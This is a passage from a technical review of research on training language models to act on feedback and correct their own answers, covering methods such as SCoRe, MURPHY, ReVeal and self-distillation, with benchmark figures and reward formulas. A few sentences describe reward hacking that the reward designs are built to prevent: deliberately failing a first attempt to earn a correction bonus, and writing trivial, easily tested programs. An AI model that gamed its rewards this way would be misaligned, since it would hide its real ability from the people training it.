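Graph colouring doesn't fit the theory. The message identifies two connected points with the same colour, but this doesn't show that any of the other colours are right, and changing one point can create a conflict somewhere else. A Blocksworld plan fits better because its actions are ordered, so the program can identify the first impossible one. The earlier actions are at least possible, although they may not lead to the goal. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure, but the first-error message did not help there. GPT-4 solved only 4% of those puzzles in a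 single attempt, so it probably understood the disguised task too poorly to use the message.

### Good feedback that the model doesn't use

A model can also fail to use correct, specific feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave several models up to ten attempts at questions from nine test sets. After each failure, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a critique using the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution. A filter removed the final answer from the critique.

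More detailed feedback helped. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the 30 AIME 2024 problems with these critiques, eight more problems than with verdicts alone. But every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by acting on all the sound feedback it received. On AIME, even the best models fell 15 to 25 percentage points short.

To find out why, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 still had not solved after ten attempts. Its labels matched human annotators' labels 96% of the time. On each test, it attributed at most 31% of the failures to poor feedback and between 63% and 100% to "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was good but the model did not act on it successfully.

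Some models failed to correct their answers because they could not do what the critique asked. One task was to multiply five-digit numbers under the rules of base-16 arithmetic, and no model got above 20% on it in ten attempts. Stubbornness better describes the failures on multiple-choice questions, where models often went back to one or two options that earlier feedback had ruled out, although eliminating rejected options would have led to the right one. When the researchers made two Llama models sample 25 answers and discard any that had already failed, accuracy rose but still fell short of the target. They found no consistent link between this behaviour and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps.

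In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models for short texts that met exact requirements, such as a fixed number of words, certain words in certain positions, or a limit on sentence length. After each draft, a program listed every remaining error, including how many words to add or delete, so the quality of the feedback was not in doubt. The models had eight revisions.

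Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. The newest frontier models have almost no trouble following exact feedback on tasks like these. This is a reason not to apply the 2025 results on feedback friction to current models without new tests, though it doesn't show that these models would use a critique of a difficult proof equally well.

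Among small models, size predicted scores poorly. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8%, Qwen3 8B 38.1% and the much larger Qwen3 32B 56.0%. Differences in the first drafts did not explain the gaps. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same Qwen-written drafts, Llama met the word-count requirements in 84.6% of cases and Qwen in 15.8%. A model's skill at using feedback can therefore differ widely from its skill at writing a first answer. Song and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the learner in their training experiments. If its advantage on these writing tasks extends to reasoning, their results may overstate how much a Qwen model of similar size would gain from the method.

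In 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of task, the model repeated an earlier draft exactly. For some of these runs, the researchers deleted the earlier conversation and kept only the task, the current draft and its feedback. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's chance of writing something new at the next revision by 42 percentage points, but raised its final success rate by only 11 points, to 21.7%.

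### Critics that make mistakes

Many critics have neither the correct answer nor a reliable checker, and the critic is often the same model that made the mistake. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) examined this case and reached the conclusion in its title. The models it tested are long out of date, but the problem isn't specific to them. Tayal and colleagues call the problem circularity, meaning that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer. For example, a model that made an error because it lacks a fact won't learn that fact by rereading its answer.

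Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a critic of its own answers. On graph colouring, self-criticism lowered success from 16% with a single attempt to 2%, because GPT-4 often replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and its critiques referred to connections that did not exist. On Blocksworld, it wrongly rejected only about 15% of correct plans, and self-criticism raised success from 40% to 55%. Success reached 87% when a reliable program instead reported the first error in a plan.

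If a reliable checker decides when to stop, a bad critic can't make the model abandon a right answer, but it can still send the model in the wrong direction after a wrong answer. Dai and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write advice on the faulty Python programs without seeing the correct version. The five models repaired 48.8% of the programs with this advice, compared with 53.1% when they read only that the code was wrong, and every model did worse with the advice. In the example with one argument too many, the advice raised several other matters, and the model added exception handling but left the faulty call unchanged.

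When GPT-4o-mini could see the correct program, the repair rate rose 14 points to 62.9%. The critic was the same in both conditions, so the gain came from access to the solution. Uninformed advice was not harmful everywhere; on 178 faults from real software projects, it did about as well as the bare message (43.4% versus 43.5%). GPT-4o-mini was weaker than most of the models it advised, and a stronger critic might have done better without the solution.

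In both this experiment and the one by Zhang and colleagues, critiques produced the largest gains when the critic had the answer. Such a critic makes fewer mistakes, but it can reveal the answer, as in the cone example, and the model may then succeed without correcting the mistake in its reasoning.

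## Rewarding the model for correcting itself over several turns

The most direct way to train on revised attempts is to treat the whole conversation as one episode and reward the model based on the outcome. The best-known early method is SCoRe, which Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They wanted the model to find its own errors, so after every first answer, right or wrong, they gave the same instruction, which begins "There might be an error in the solution above", and asked for a rewritten solution. A checker scored both answers during training, but the model never saw the scores.

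Before training, the instruction lowered accuracy. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of 500 competition problems from the MATH collection on its first attempt but only 41.4% on its second, because it changed far more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

### Why imitating corrections failed

An obvious remedy is to train the model to imitate good corrections. Kumar and colleagues tried two versions. In one, they sampled two-attempt conversations from the model and kept those in which a right answer followed a wrong one. In the other, they paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem, as if the second corrected the first. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right.

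| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Problems repaired | Problems spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections and right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Joined pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Joined pairs and right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
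| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

When every example begins with a wrong answer, the model can't learn when to leave an answer alone. The right-to-right examples fixed that, but they also taught the model to leave wrong answers alone. After training on joined pairs with these examples added, it didn't correct any wrong answers or spoil any right ones.

The examples also go out of date, because as training changes the model, it starts to make different mistakes from those in the collected data. The model trained on joined pairs got steadily better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model, but worse at correcting its own. A programming experiment with Gemini 1.0 Pro found the same pattern. After training on joined pairs, the model could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%, but its second attempts at its own programs were 1.8 points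 worse than its first.

### How SCoRe avoids repeating the first answer

Reinforcement learning samples answers from the current policy, so the model trains on its current mistakes rather than outdated ones. But this doesn't make the model correct itself. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded the second attempt in the ordinary way, accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them didn't grow. The model soon stopped proposing a different answer on the second attempt.

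On the training problems, the model can earn the same reward by learning to correct its mistakes or by learning to give its best answer on the first attempt and then repeat it. Before training, it already tends to give similar answers on both attempts, so it learns to repeat its answer.

SCoRe counters this in two stages. With r₀ as the score of the first attempt and r₁ as the score of the second, the first stage maximises

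E[r₁] − β · KL(π(· | x₀) ‖ π_ref(· | x₀)).

The KL term measures how far the distribution of first answers has moved from that of the original model, π_ref. For mathematics, β was 0.1, ten times the weight of the usual penalty for drifting. Since this penalty keeps the first answers nearly fixed, the model can only increase its reward by making its second answers better than its first.

The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second, α(r₁ − r₀), with α set to 10.

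| First attempt → second attempt | Reward for the first | Reward for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 0 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Right → right | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Right → wrong | 1 | 0 − 10 = −10 |

A model earns a total of 11 points if it fails the first attempt and corrects itself on the second, but only 2 if it is right both times. Training on that total would therefore reward the model for deliberately failing the first attempt. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by crediting each attempt only with its own reward, so the first attempt gets no credit for the bonus the model earns by correcting itself.

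This rule also makes the bonus simpler than it looks. Whether the first answer was right or wrong, a right second answer earns 11 points more than a wrong one. Without the bonus, the difference would be 1 point. On average, the bonus works like an elevenfold weight on the second attempt, relative to the first attempt and to the penalty for drifting.

SCoRe's main result is that training raised the change in accuracy between the first and second attempts from −11.2 points to +4.4, a gain of 15.6 points. Of that gain, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The 1.2 points slightly understate the improvement in correction, because the trained model had fewer wrong answers left to correct. It corrected about one in seven of them, compared with one in ten before training. Corrections mattered more in programming. On HumanEval,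 a set of short Python problems, the second attempt added 12.2 points after training and 3.0 before.

Removing the first stage cut the improvement between attempts on MATH from 4.4 points to 2.2, and removing the bonus cut it to 2.6. On 500 problems, those differences are only 11 and 9 problems, so the evidence for each part's individual contribution is weak. There is better evidence that the trained second attempt is worth the extra computation. With 32 solutions generated per problem in total, a majority vote over 32 separate solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 solutions and having the model correct each one once raised it by 10.5.

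### What a bare "try again" changes

In SCoRe, the model isn't told whether its first answer was right, so repeating it is a reasonable strategy. *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Du and Fu, 2025) removed that incentive by ending the conversation as soon as an answer is right. If the conversation continues, the last answer was wrong, and repeating it gets no reward.

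They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,000 mathematics questions using PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. For each question, they randomly set a limit of one to five attempts and told the model how many it had left. A right answer earned +1 however many attempts it took, a wrong answer in the correct format earned −0.5, and anything else earned −1. The training had no second stage or bonus.

Averaged over five mathematics tests, the model solved 45.6% of problems with one attempt, 52.5% with two and 53.8% with four. A copy trained on single answers improved only from 42.3% to 43.2% with a second attempt. Chung and colleagues don't compare these figures with new attempts made without information about the failure, so part of the seven-point gain may come from trying again.

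In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined why a model trained on single answers gains so little from extra turns. When their single-turn model failed a question five times in a row, it gave the same answer every time in about 70% of cases. They also compared several published models before and after single-turn training, and the share of distinct answers fell in every one. It fell from 78.0% to 65.7% for a 32B model trained with DAPO, and from 38.0% to 15.4% for a 1.5B model trained with another GRPO variant.

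This is what one would expect if training sharpens the model's answers and the model takes no notice of the feedback. If q(y) is the probability of answer y, two independent draws agree with probability

Σ q(y)².

A model that splits its answers evenly between two options repeats itself half the time. If training moves the split to 90–10, the model repeats itself 82% of the time (0.81 + 0.01). The trained model is usually better on its first attempt, but it gains less from retrying.

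Liu and colleagues' remedy was to train over several turns with nothing more than "try again" after each wrong answer. A right answer on turn t earns γᵗ, with γ = 0.5, so it is worth 0.5 on the first turn, 0.25 on the second and 0.125 on the third. They also subtract a penalty for repetition,

λ(1 − E/T),

where E is the number of different answers and T the number of turns. Five identical wrong answers cost 0.8λ, and five different ones cost nothing. The share of non-repeated answers rose from 80% to over 90% during training. Halving the reward each turn cut the number of attempts by roughly 10% compared with a constant reward, without lowering the success rate.

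The main model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It solved 79.7% of held-out mathematics questions within five attempts after single-turn training, and 88.5% after five-turn training. The single-turn baseline also had five attempts per question, sampled independently, so the number of attempts alone doesn't explain the difference. In another experiment, training and testing with "try again" in the prompt gave a peak success rate over 8% higher than leaving the feedback blank.

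The gains on general knowledge are harder to interpret. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, success within five attempts rose from 66.8% with single-turn training to 85.2% with multi-turn training. But MMLU questions have four options, so a model that never repeated an answer would always find the right one by its fourth attempt, even if it knew nothing about the subject. The untrained model scored 75.2%, so single-turn training lowered the score, probably by making the model more likely to repeat wrong answers.

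### Giving credit to a useful failure

Code gives the model richer feedback than "try again", which raises the question of how to assign credit. Suppose a program fails, its error message shows that the model forgot a case, and the next program works. Should training make the failed program more or less likely?

*MURPHY* (Ekbote, Lingam and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy on a tree of programs and their revisions. The policy writes eight programs for a problem, and each program's score is the share of tests it passes. For every program that fails a test, the trainer builds a new prompt from the problem, the program and the test results, and the policy writes eight revisions, giving up to 8 + 64 = 72 programs in total. The trainer then passes scores back from the revisions to the programs they came from, and applies GRPO separately within each group of eight.

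There are two ways to pass the scores back. The maximum rule gives a failed program the best score among itself and its revisions. The averaging rule, as the longer version of the paper, *MURPHY* (2025), defines it for two turns, is

(own score + γ × average score of the revisions) / 2.

For example, program A might pass 40% of the tests and B 60%. One of A's eight revisions passes every test and the other seven still pass 40%, while all of B's revisions stay at 60%. Under the maximum rule, A gets 1.0 and B gets 0.6, so training favours A. Under the averaging rule with γ = 1, A gets (0.4 + 0.475)/2, or about 0.44, and B still gets 0.6.

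The weakness of the maximum rule is that a bad program gets full marks if any of its revisions succeeds. With eight revisions, each with a 10% chance of success, this happens 57% of the time. The program then scores the same as one that was right the first time, so the rule gives the model no reason to prefer a correct first attempt. In practice, the maximum rule still did at least as well as the averaging rule after three attempts. With OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it reached 52.2% on HumanEval, compared with 41.9% for averaging. Ekbote and colleagues explain that averaging dilutes the signal when only one revision in eight succeeds.

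They also trained ordinary GRPO models with 72 rollouts per problem, to match the number of programs MURPHY writes. At test time, they gave each model up to three tries, with feedback from a few visible tests, and then scored its program on hidden tests.

| Model and test | GRPO, one attempt | MURPHY, one attempt | GRPO, three attempts | MURPHY, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, HumanEval | 77.4% | 79.7% | 82.1% | 86.6% |
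| Qwen3-1.7B, MBPP | 45.9% | 44.7% | 57.2% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, BigCodeBench-Hard | 10.6% | 7.0% | 20.5% | 20.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B, HumanEval | 41.3% | 45.5% | 43.7% | 52.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B, MBPP | 32.9% | 29.3% | 35.8% | 39.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B, BigCodeBench-Hard | 0.7% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.4% |

MURPHY beats GRPO by an average of 3.7 points when the model gets three attempts, but trails it by 0.1 points when the model gets one. The largest lead, 8.5 points for OLMo on HumanEval, is partly due to a weak baseline, since GRPO with only eight rollouts scored 48.2% on that test.

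Much of the extra computation was avoidable. *MURPHY* reports that the trainer can discard groups of revisions whose scores barely differ, since the model learns little from them under GRPO. Keeping 40 of the 72 programs cut weight-update time by 74% and total training time per step by 21%, while lowering three-attempt scores by less than a point.

### When the model writes its own tests

MURPHY needs tests to exist before the model starts work. *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write them. In each round, the model writes a program, then test cases with the outputs it expects, and a Python interpreter runs the program on the tests. During training, a known correct solution filters out invalid tests, but after training there is no such filter, so the model has to write good tests itself.

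All tokens in the conversation share a reward for the final program, and each part also gets its own reward. The first program's reward is the share of hidden tests it passes, and each later program's reward is only its improvement over the previous one. The reward for the model's test cases is the share that agree with the correct solution, plus the improvement in the next program.

For example, suppose the first program passes 40% of the hidden tests, 90% of the model's own test cases are valid, and the second program passes 70% of the hidden tests. The first program earns 0.4, the test cases earn 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, and the second program earns 0.3. The rewards for the two programs add up to 0.7, the second program's pass rate, so failing on purpose and then recovering doesn't increase their total. The programs' rewards also don't depend on the quality of the test cases, because otherwise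 the model could write trivial programs that are easy to test.

Jin and colleagues trained a 32B model with at most three rounds of testing and revision per problem. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, its accuracy was 34.8% after one round, 36.7% after three and 38.7% after 25. A copy trained on single answers scored 32.8%. The same process of testing and revision didn't help that copy, which scored 33.4% after one round and 33.0% after eight. The trained model's success over many samples (pass@k) rose too.

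The ability to write tests accounts for a good part of the later gains. Pairing the trained program writer with the untrained test writer raised accuracy from 34.6% to 36.8% over eight rounds. With both trained, accuracy reached 37.7%, and no correct program became incorrect during these rounds.

*MURPHY* later compared its method with ReVeal on LiveCodeBench, using Qwen3-4B. MURPHY scored higher at every level of difficulty and trained in about 11 hours, compared with 23 for ReVeal. ReVeal used its own prompts and self-written tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how each method assigns credit.

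### Better first answers, or better use of later turns?

All of these methods improve later attempts, but their effect on the first attempt is small, and it is positive in some experiments and negative in others. SCoRe's first answers on MATH were 1.8 points worse than those of a model trained only on single answers. The first answers of Chung and colleagues' model were about three points better on average, but the results varied by benchmark. It solved two more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 and ten fewer of the 500 on MATH500. Liu and colleagues also report better first attempts. On Song and colleagues' grid puzzle, first answers were as good after two-turn training as after single-turn training.

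ReVeal's first programs were two points better than the single-turn model's, but only with the full set of rewards. When Jin and colleagues rewarded only the final outcome, first-round accuracy was 32.7%, about the same as the single-turn model's 32.8%. It still rose to 36.1% after eight rounds. Adding only the reward for programs, or only the reward for tests, slightly lowered first-round accuracy.

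*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (November 2026) examines this question in the most detail. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on several interactive tasks, mostly with GRPO and a reward for finishing the task. The model crosses a grid in FrozenLake, submits programs and sees the test results in DeepCoder-MT, calls software tools in BFCL, and queries a database in InterCode-SQL.

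Cutting the number of turns let the untrained models catch up, whereas sampling more runs, as an earlier section described, did not. The researchers told the model its turn limit in advance and measured how often at least one of eight runs succeeded within it. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B, and the "mixed" columns are for a variant of the training described later.

| Task (full number of turns) | Untrained, ¼ of turns | GRPO, ¼ of turns | Mixed, ¼ of turns | Untrained, all turns | GRPO, all turns | Mixed, all turns |
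|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| BFCL (24) | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

With all its turns, the GRPO model scored 4 to 13 points higher than the model before training on all four tasks. With a quarter of the turns, it was level on one task and behind on three. Some FrozenLake maps and BFCL problems can't be finished that quickly, but a single submission is enough in principle for every programming and database problem. The larger model showed a stronger reversal on DeepCoder-MT, scoring 42.8% before training and 31.5% after with a quarter of the turns.

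To find out where the trained model's advantage came from, the researchers stopped runs partway through and had the trained and untrained models each choose the next action 16 times from the same position. Half the positions came from the untrained model's runs and half from the trained model's. In FrozenLake they could calculate the exact value of every move, and in DeepCoder-MT they scored each program by the tests it passed. The trained model chose better at only 42.8% of the positions in FrozenLake and 46.8% in DeepCoder-MT.

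They then created positions that followed a mistake. In FrozenLake they made a random move that led away from the goal, and in DeepCoder-MT they had a small model damage the program. From these positions, the trained model made the better choice 65.7% of the time in FrozenLake and 67.3% in DeepCoder-MT. When both models continued to the end, the trained model succeeded in 51.3% of FrozenLake runs, compared with 38.6% for the untrained model, and in 38.5% of programming runs, compared with 22.9%.

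Mistakes that researchers plant may be easier to spot than the model's own. A smaller test on BFCL avoids this problem by using 191 tool calls that had really failed, about half from each model. The trained model corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model, so the gain in recovery doesn't depend on artificial errors.

The pattern developed gradually during training on DeepCoder-MT, where the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.097. The second figure was measured on 512 fixed positions from the original model's runs. Those positions may have become less typical of the trained model's runs, so part of the decline could reflect unfamiliar situations.

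The researchers also infer that a model can improve at whole tasks without choosing better individual actions, because training makes it more reliable at stringing ordinary actions together. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the untrained model assigned the trained model's individual actions almost as high a probability as its own. Yet the trained model assigned its own successful runs a far higher total probability than the untrained model did, a difference of about 228 in log-probability.

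I find this less convincing than the recovery tests. A model usually gives its own output a higher probability than another model does. The comparison of single actions also leaves out the reasoning the model writes before acting, while the comparison of whole runs includes it. Training could have produced much of that difference just by changing how the model words its reasoning.

The models depended on many turns because of how they were trained, and the researchers could largely remove this dependence. As in two-turn training, the reward alone doesn't favour succeeding sooner, so a poor start does little harm if the model has turns left to recover. Their variant, BudgetMix, draws a different turn limit for each group of runs, from 10% to 100% of the full number, so a slow run gets no reward when the limit is low. Averaged over both model sizes, all four tasks and three training algorithms,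 BudgetMix raised success by 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns and by about one point with all the turns. The quality of single actions no longer fell.

On a ten-turn task, BudgetMix gives one group in ten a single turn, so the model trains on the single-turn objective for those groups. Chung and colleagues had done much the same in 2025, using random limits that gave the model only one attempt at about a fifth of the questions. This may be why its first answers did not get worse.

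## Training the first answer on corrected attempts

Rewarding a model over several turns mainly improves its later attempts. A more direct way to improve the first answer is to train the model to give its revised answer when the prompt contains only the question, without the failed attempt or the feedback. Researchers call this approach *self-distillation* because the model with feedback in its prompt acts as the teacher for the same model without it.

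Let x₀ be the question, x₁ the same question followed by a failed attempt and its critique, and y₁ the revised attempt. If y₁ is right, two-turn GRPO raises log π(y₁ | x₁), the log-probability of that answer with the critique in the prompt. This teaches the model to answer well when it has a critique. Self-distillation uses the same answer and score but raises log π(y₁ | x₀), which teaches the model to answer well from the question alone.

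A simulated task in Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, shows how much this can matter. Each hard problem requires four decisions on which the untrained policy has no preference, and each comes with a written solution. When the researchers kept the full solution in the prompt during training, the policy could copy the final answer from it. Without the solution it scored 1%, the same as guessing. Their own method used the solutions only to find right answers, and then trained the policy to give those answers to the bare problem. It scored 99.5% on new hard problems. (It also revealed the solutions gradually, so the prompt was not the only difference.)

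### What an exact correction costs

The revised attempts come from π(· | x₁), but the trainer wants to improve π(· | x₀). The standard correction for samples from the wrong distribution is to multiply each one by an *importance weight*, here

w(y) = π(y | x₀) / π(y | x₁).

Song and colleagues start from this correction. The average weighted score of the revised attempts is

E[w(y₁) R(x₀, y₁)] = Σ π(y | x₁) · [π(y | x₀) / π(y | x₁)] · R(x₀, y) = Σ π(y | x₀) R(x₀, y),

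where the sums run over all possible answers y. The probabilities after feedback cancel, and what remains is the single-turn objective for that question. Revised attempts can therefore stand in for first attempts without any bias, provided that the feedback never makes a possible answer impossible.

If a right answer has probability 0.1 after feedback and 0.000001 before it, its weight is 0.00001. The model produces this answer in one sample out of ten instead of one in a million, but each occurrence counts for only a hundred-thousandth as much. On average, the push towards the answer is exactly the same as without feedback. This is because the weighted update reproduces the gradient of the single-turn objective, which gives almost no credit to an answer the model almost never writes. With an exact correction, the model therefore barely learns the rare answers that the feedback was meant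 to supply.

The reverse case makes training unstable. An answer with probability 0.1 before feedback and 0.000001 after it gets a weight of 100,000. It rarely appears among the revised attempts, but when it does, it outweighs everything else in the batch. A model's most common mistakes may well be answers of this kind, since a good critique makes them much less likely.

Long answers make the ratios extreme, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. On AIME 2024, Song and colleagues found that the log of the ratio between the two probabilities averaged 0.13 for a single token, a factor of 1.14, and 142 for a whole answer, a factor of about 10⁶². A trainer can compute the ratio token by token and clip it to a narrow range around 1, which makes updates steadier but introduces some bias. Song and colleagues tried two clipping rules, and training was unstable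 with both.

They therefore drop the weight. The update for a revised attempt becomes

A(y₁) ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀),

where A is its advantage. The rare answer in the example now counts in full each time it appears, so the average push towards it is 100,000 times as strong.

The drawback is that the update no longer maximises the expected score of the first answer. It trains the model to write as it does when it can see feedback, including anything that makes sense only because of the feedback. One example from Song and colleagues ends with the sum 54,872 + 1,969. The first attempt gets it wrong, and the critique gives the correct total, 56,841. The revised attempt gets 56,861, then says "No, we must do it precisely" and gives 56,841 without redoing the working. This switch is easy to explain with the critique in the prompt, but when the trainer removes the critique, the model learns to jump from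 a wrong sum to a right one for no visible reason.

### Which average to subtract

The trainer still has to turn the score of a revised attempt into an advantage. Multi-turn GRPO usually subtracts the average score of the group's revised attempts, but this works badly when the feedback is effective, because a group gives no update if all its revised attempts are right. If 95% of revised attempts are right, this happens in about 66% of groups of eight (0.95⁸), even though the model may still fail these questions every time on its first attempt.

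Song and colleagues instead subtract the average score of the group's first attempts. If all eight first attempts fail and all eight revised attempts succeed, each revised attempt has an advantage of +1. If two of the first attempts succeed, a correct revised attempt gets +0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25. The update shrinks as the first attempts improve and it is no longer needed.

Song and colleagues prove that subtracting the first-turn average leaves the expected update unchanged, but the proof relies on the importance weight, which their final algorithm leaves out. Without the weight, the choice of baseline affects what the model learns. With the first-turn average as the baseline, the average advantage of a revised attempt equals the second-turn success rate minus the first-turn success rate. If those rates are 95% and 10%, the average advantage is +0.85, so on balance the update trains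 the model to imitate the revised attempts, including their style. Subtracting the second-turn average instead makes the average advantage zero, and the update then only favours right revisions over wrong ones. The first-turn average may help as much through this extra imitation as through avoiding empty groups.

On a question where every first attempt fails, the first-turn average is 0, so self-distillation gives right revisions a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0. This is the same as *rejection sampling*, an older method that imitates only the right revisions. The two methods differ on questions that the model sometimes solves on the first attempt, where self-distillation also pushes the model away from wrong revisions and gives right ones less weight. In tests on a logic puzzle and on competition mathematics, self-distillation did better with the first-turn average than with the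 second-turn average, and both versions did better than rejection sampling.

### Large gains on puzzles, small ones on mathematics

The full training procedure combines the self-distillation update with ordinary two-turn GRPO, with GRPO given a tenth of its usual weight. The table shows how often the model's first answer, given without feedback, was right. In Knights and Knaves, the model reads statements from five islanders and must work out which of them always lie and which always tell the truth. Binary Matrix and Shortest Path are the distance and route puzzles described earlier.

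| Test | Before training | GRPO, one turn | GRPO, two turns | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% |
| MATH500, after training on 17,000 problems | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% |
| MATH500, after training on 103,000 harder problems | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% |

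Two-turn GRPO is the most informative comparison because it also uses critiques and samples revised attempts. On Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path, its first answers were no better than those of single-turn GRPO, while self-distillation scored more than twice as high as two-turn GRPO. Each puzzle type had 200 test problems, so gaps of about 45 points are too large to be due to chance. On Binary Matrix, however, two-turn training alone had already improved the first answers, and self-distillation added only 2.6 points, or about five problems.

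Training the weights was essential on the puzzles. Feedback Descent, which uses feedback to rewrite the prompt without changing the weights, scored only 5.5% on Knights and Knaves. It did much better at story writing, where a judge model gave it 8.25 out of ten, compared with 6.83 for single-turn GRPO and 8.80 for self-distillation.

The less a critique improves the second attempt, the more of its benefit the model has already learned to get on the first. On Knights and Knaves, a critique raised accuracy by 28.4 points after two-turn GRPO (from 35.2% to 63.6%) but by only 9.4 points after self-distillation (from 80.2% to 89.6%). The gain did not shrink on MATH500, where, with the smaller training set, a critique added 16.9 points after two-turn GRPO and 17.7 after self-distillation.

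Before any training, critiques raised Llama's accuracy on MATH500 from 37.6% to 58.3%, but they made no difference on Shortest Path and Binary Matrix. Self-distillation therefore added least on MATH500, the test where the untrained model used critiques best. A likely reason is that the puzzles in a family all need the same procedure, so a correction to one applies to thousands of others, while a critique that finds an arithmetic slip in one competition problem is little help with the next. Song and colleagues give a related explanation, that the training and test puzzles were more alike than the training and test mathematics problems.

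The untrained model's scores also suggest why the procedure keeps some ordinary GRPO. If critiques don't help the model at first, its revised attempts are no better than its first ones, and it gains nothing by imitating them. The GRPO term rewards right answers given after a critique, so it can train the model to use critiques and make the revised attempts worth imitating. Song and colleagues don't test the procedure without this term.

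One test of whether the critique's content mattered was to replace it with a single sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. With two-turn GRPO, the change made little difference to first answers on Knights and Knaves, which fits the finding that the benefit of feedback did not carry over to first answers on that task under GRPO.

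Some of the improvement may come from learning from a stronger model. The critic did not have the correct answers, but it was much larger than the learner and could often work them out. Song and colleagues don't compare their method with imitating the critic's solutions, so it is unclear whether the learner gains more from the critiques than it would from those solutions.

A revision with the right answer can also contain poor reasoning. In one Knights and Knaves example, the fourteen-step revision describes several ways to solve the puzzle, carries out none of them, and then states the right answer. With five islanders there are only 32 possible answers, so the model could have guessed. The update would still raise the probability of all fourteen steps.

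### Adding one revision to the group

Critique-GRPO, the training method proposed by Zhang and colleagues, puts a revised attempt at each question into the same group as the first attempts.

1. The model samples seven answers, and a checker scores each one 1 or 0.
2. GPT-4o writes a critique of each answer. If its verdict disagrees with the checker, it has to write another.
3. If all seven answers are wrong, the model revises each of them with its critique in view.
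4. The trainer keeps one revision, choosing a right one if there is any.
5. The trainer computes advantages over the combined group of eight, and trains the model to give all eight answers to the bare question.

If the chosen revision is right, the group's average score is 0.125. The revision has an advantage of +0.875 and each failed answer −0.125, so a group that would have given no update now gives one. If the revision is wrong, all eight scores are 0 and nothing happens. Zhang and colleagues write that their method also penalises wrong revisions, but this is impossible if the model revises only when every first answer has failed. (The pseudocode in their appendix leaves out that condition. Without it, a wrong revision could have a negative advantage.)

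Revisions were limited to one in eight because, with larger shares, the model's answers suddenly became much more random late in training and performance fell.

Like Song and colleagues, they do without the importance weight, but they don't treat every token equally. Let p be the probability that the current model, seeing only the question, gives to a token of the revised answer. The objective replaces the usual GRPO probability ratio with a *shaping function*, which Zhang and colleagues took from earlier work on learning from other models' solutions:

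f(p) = p / (p + γ), with γ = 0.1.

The derivative of this function shows how strongly the update changes the token's log-probability. The strength is

γp / (p + γ)²,

multiplied by the advantage.

| Probability of the token | Strength of the update |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.139 |
| 0.1 | 0.250 |
| 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The function gives the strongest update to tokens with a probability of 0.1, three times as strong as for a token the model is certain of. At 0.01 the update is only as strong as for a certain token, and at 0.0001 it is about 250 times weaker than at its peak. The model therefore learns most from steps it finds unlikely but plausible, and very little from steps it would almost never take, so Zhang and colleagues' description of the function as a way to emphasise unfamiliar tokens is only partly true. The discount is still far milder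 than a full importance weight, because it applies to each token separately and does not multiply over the whole answer.

### Results of Critique-GRPO

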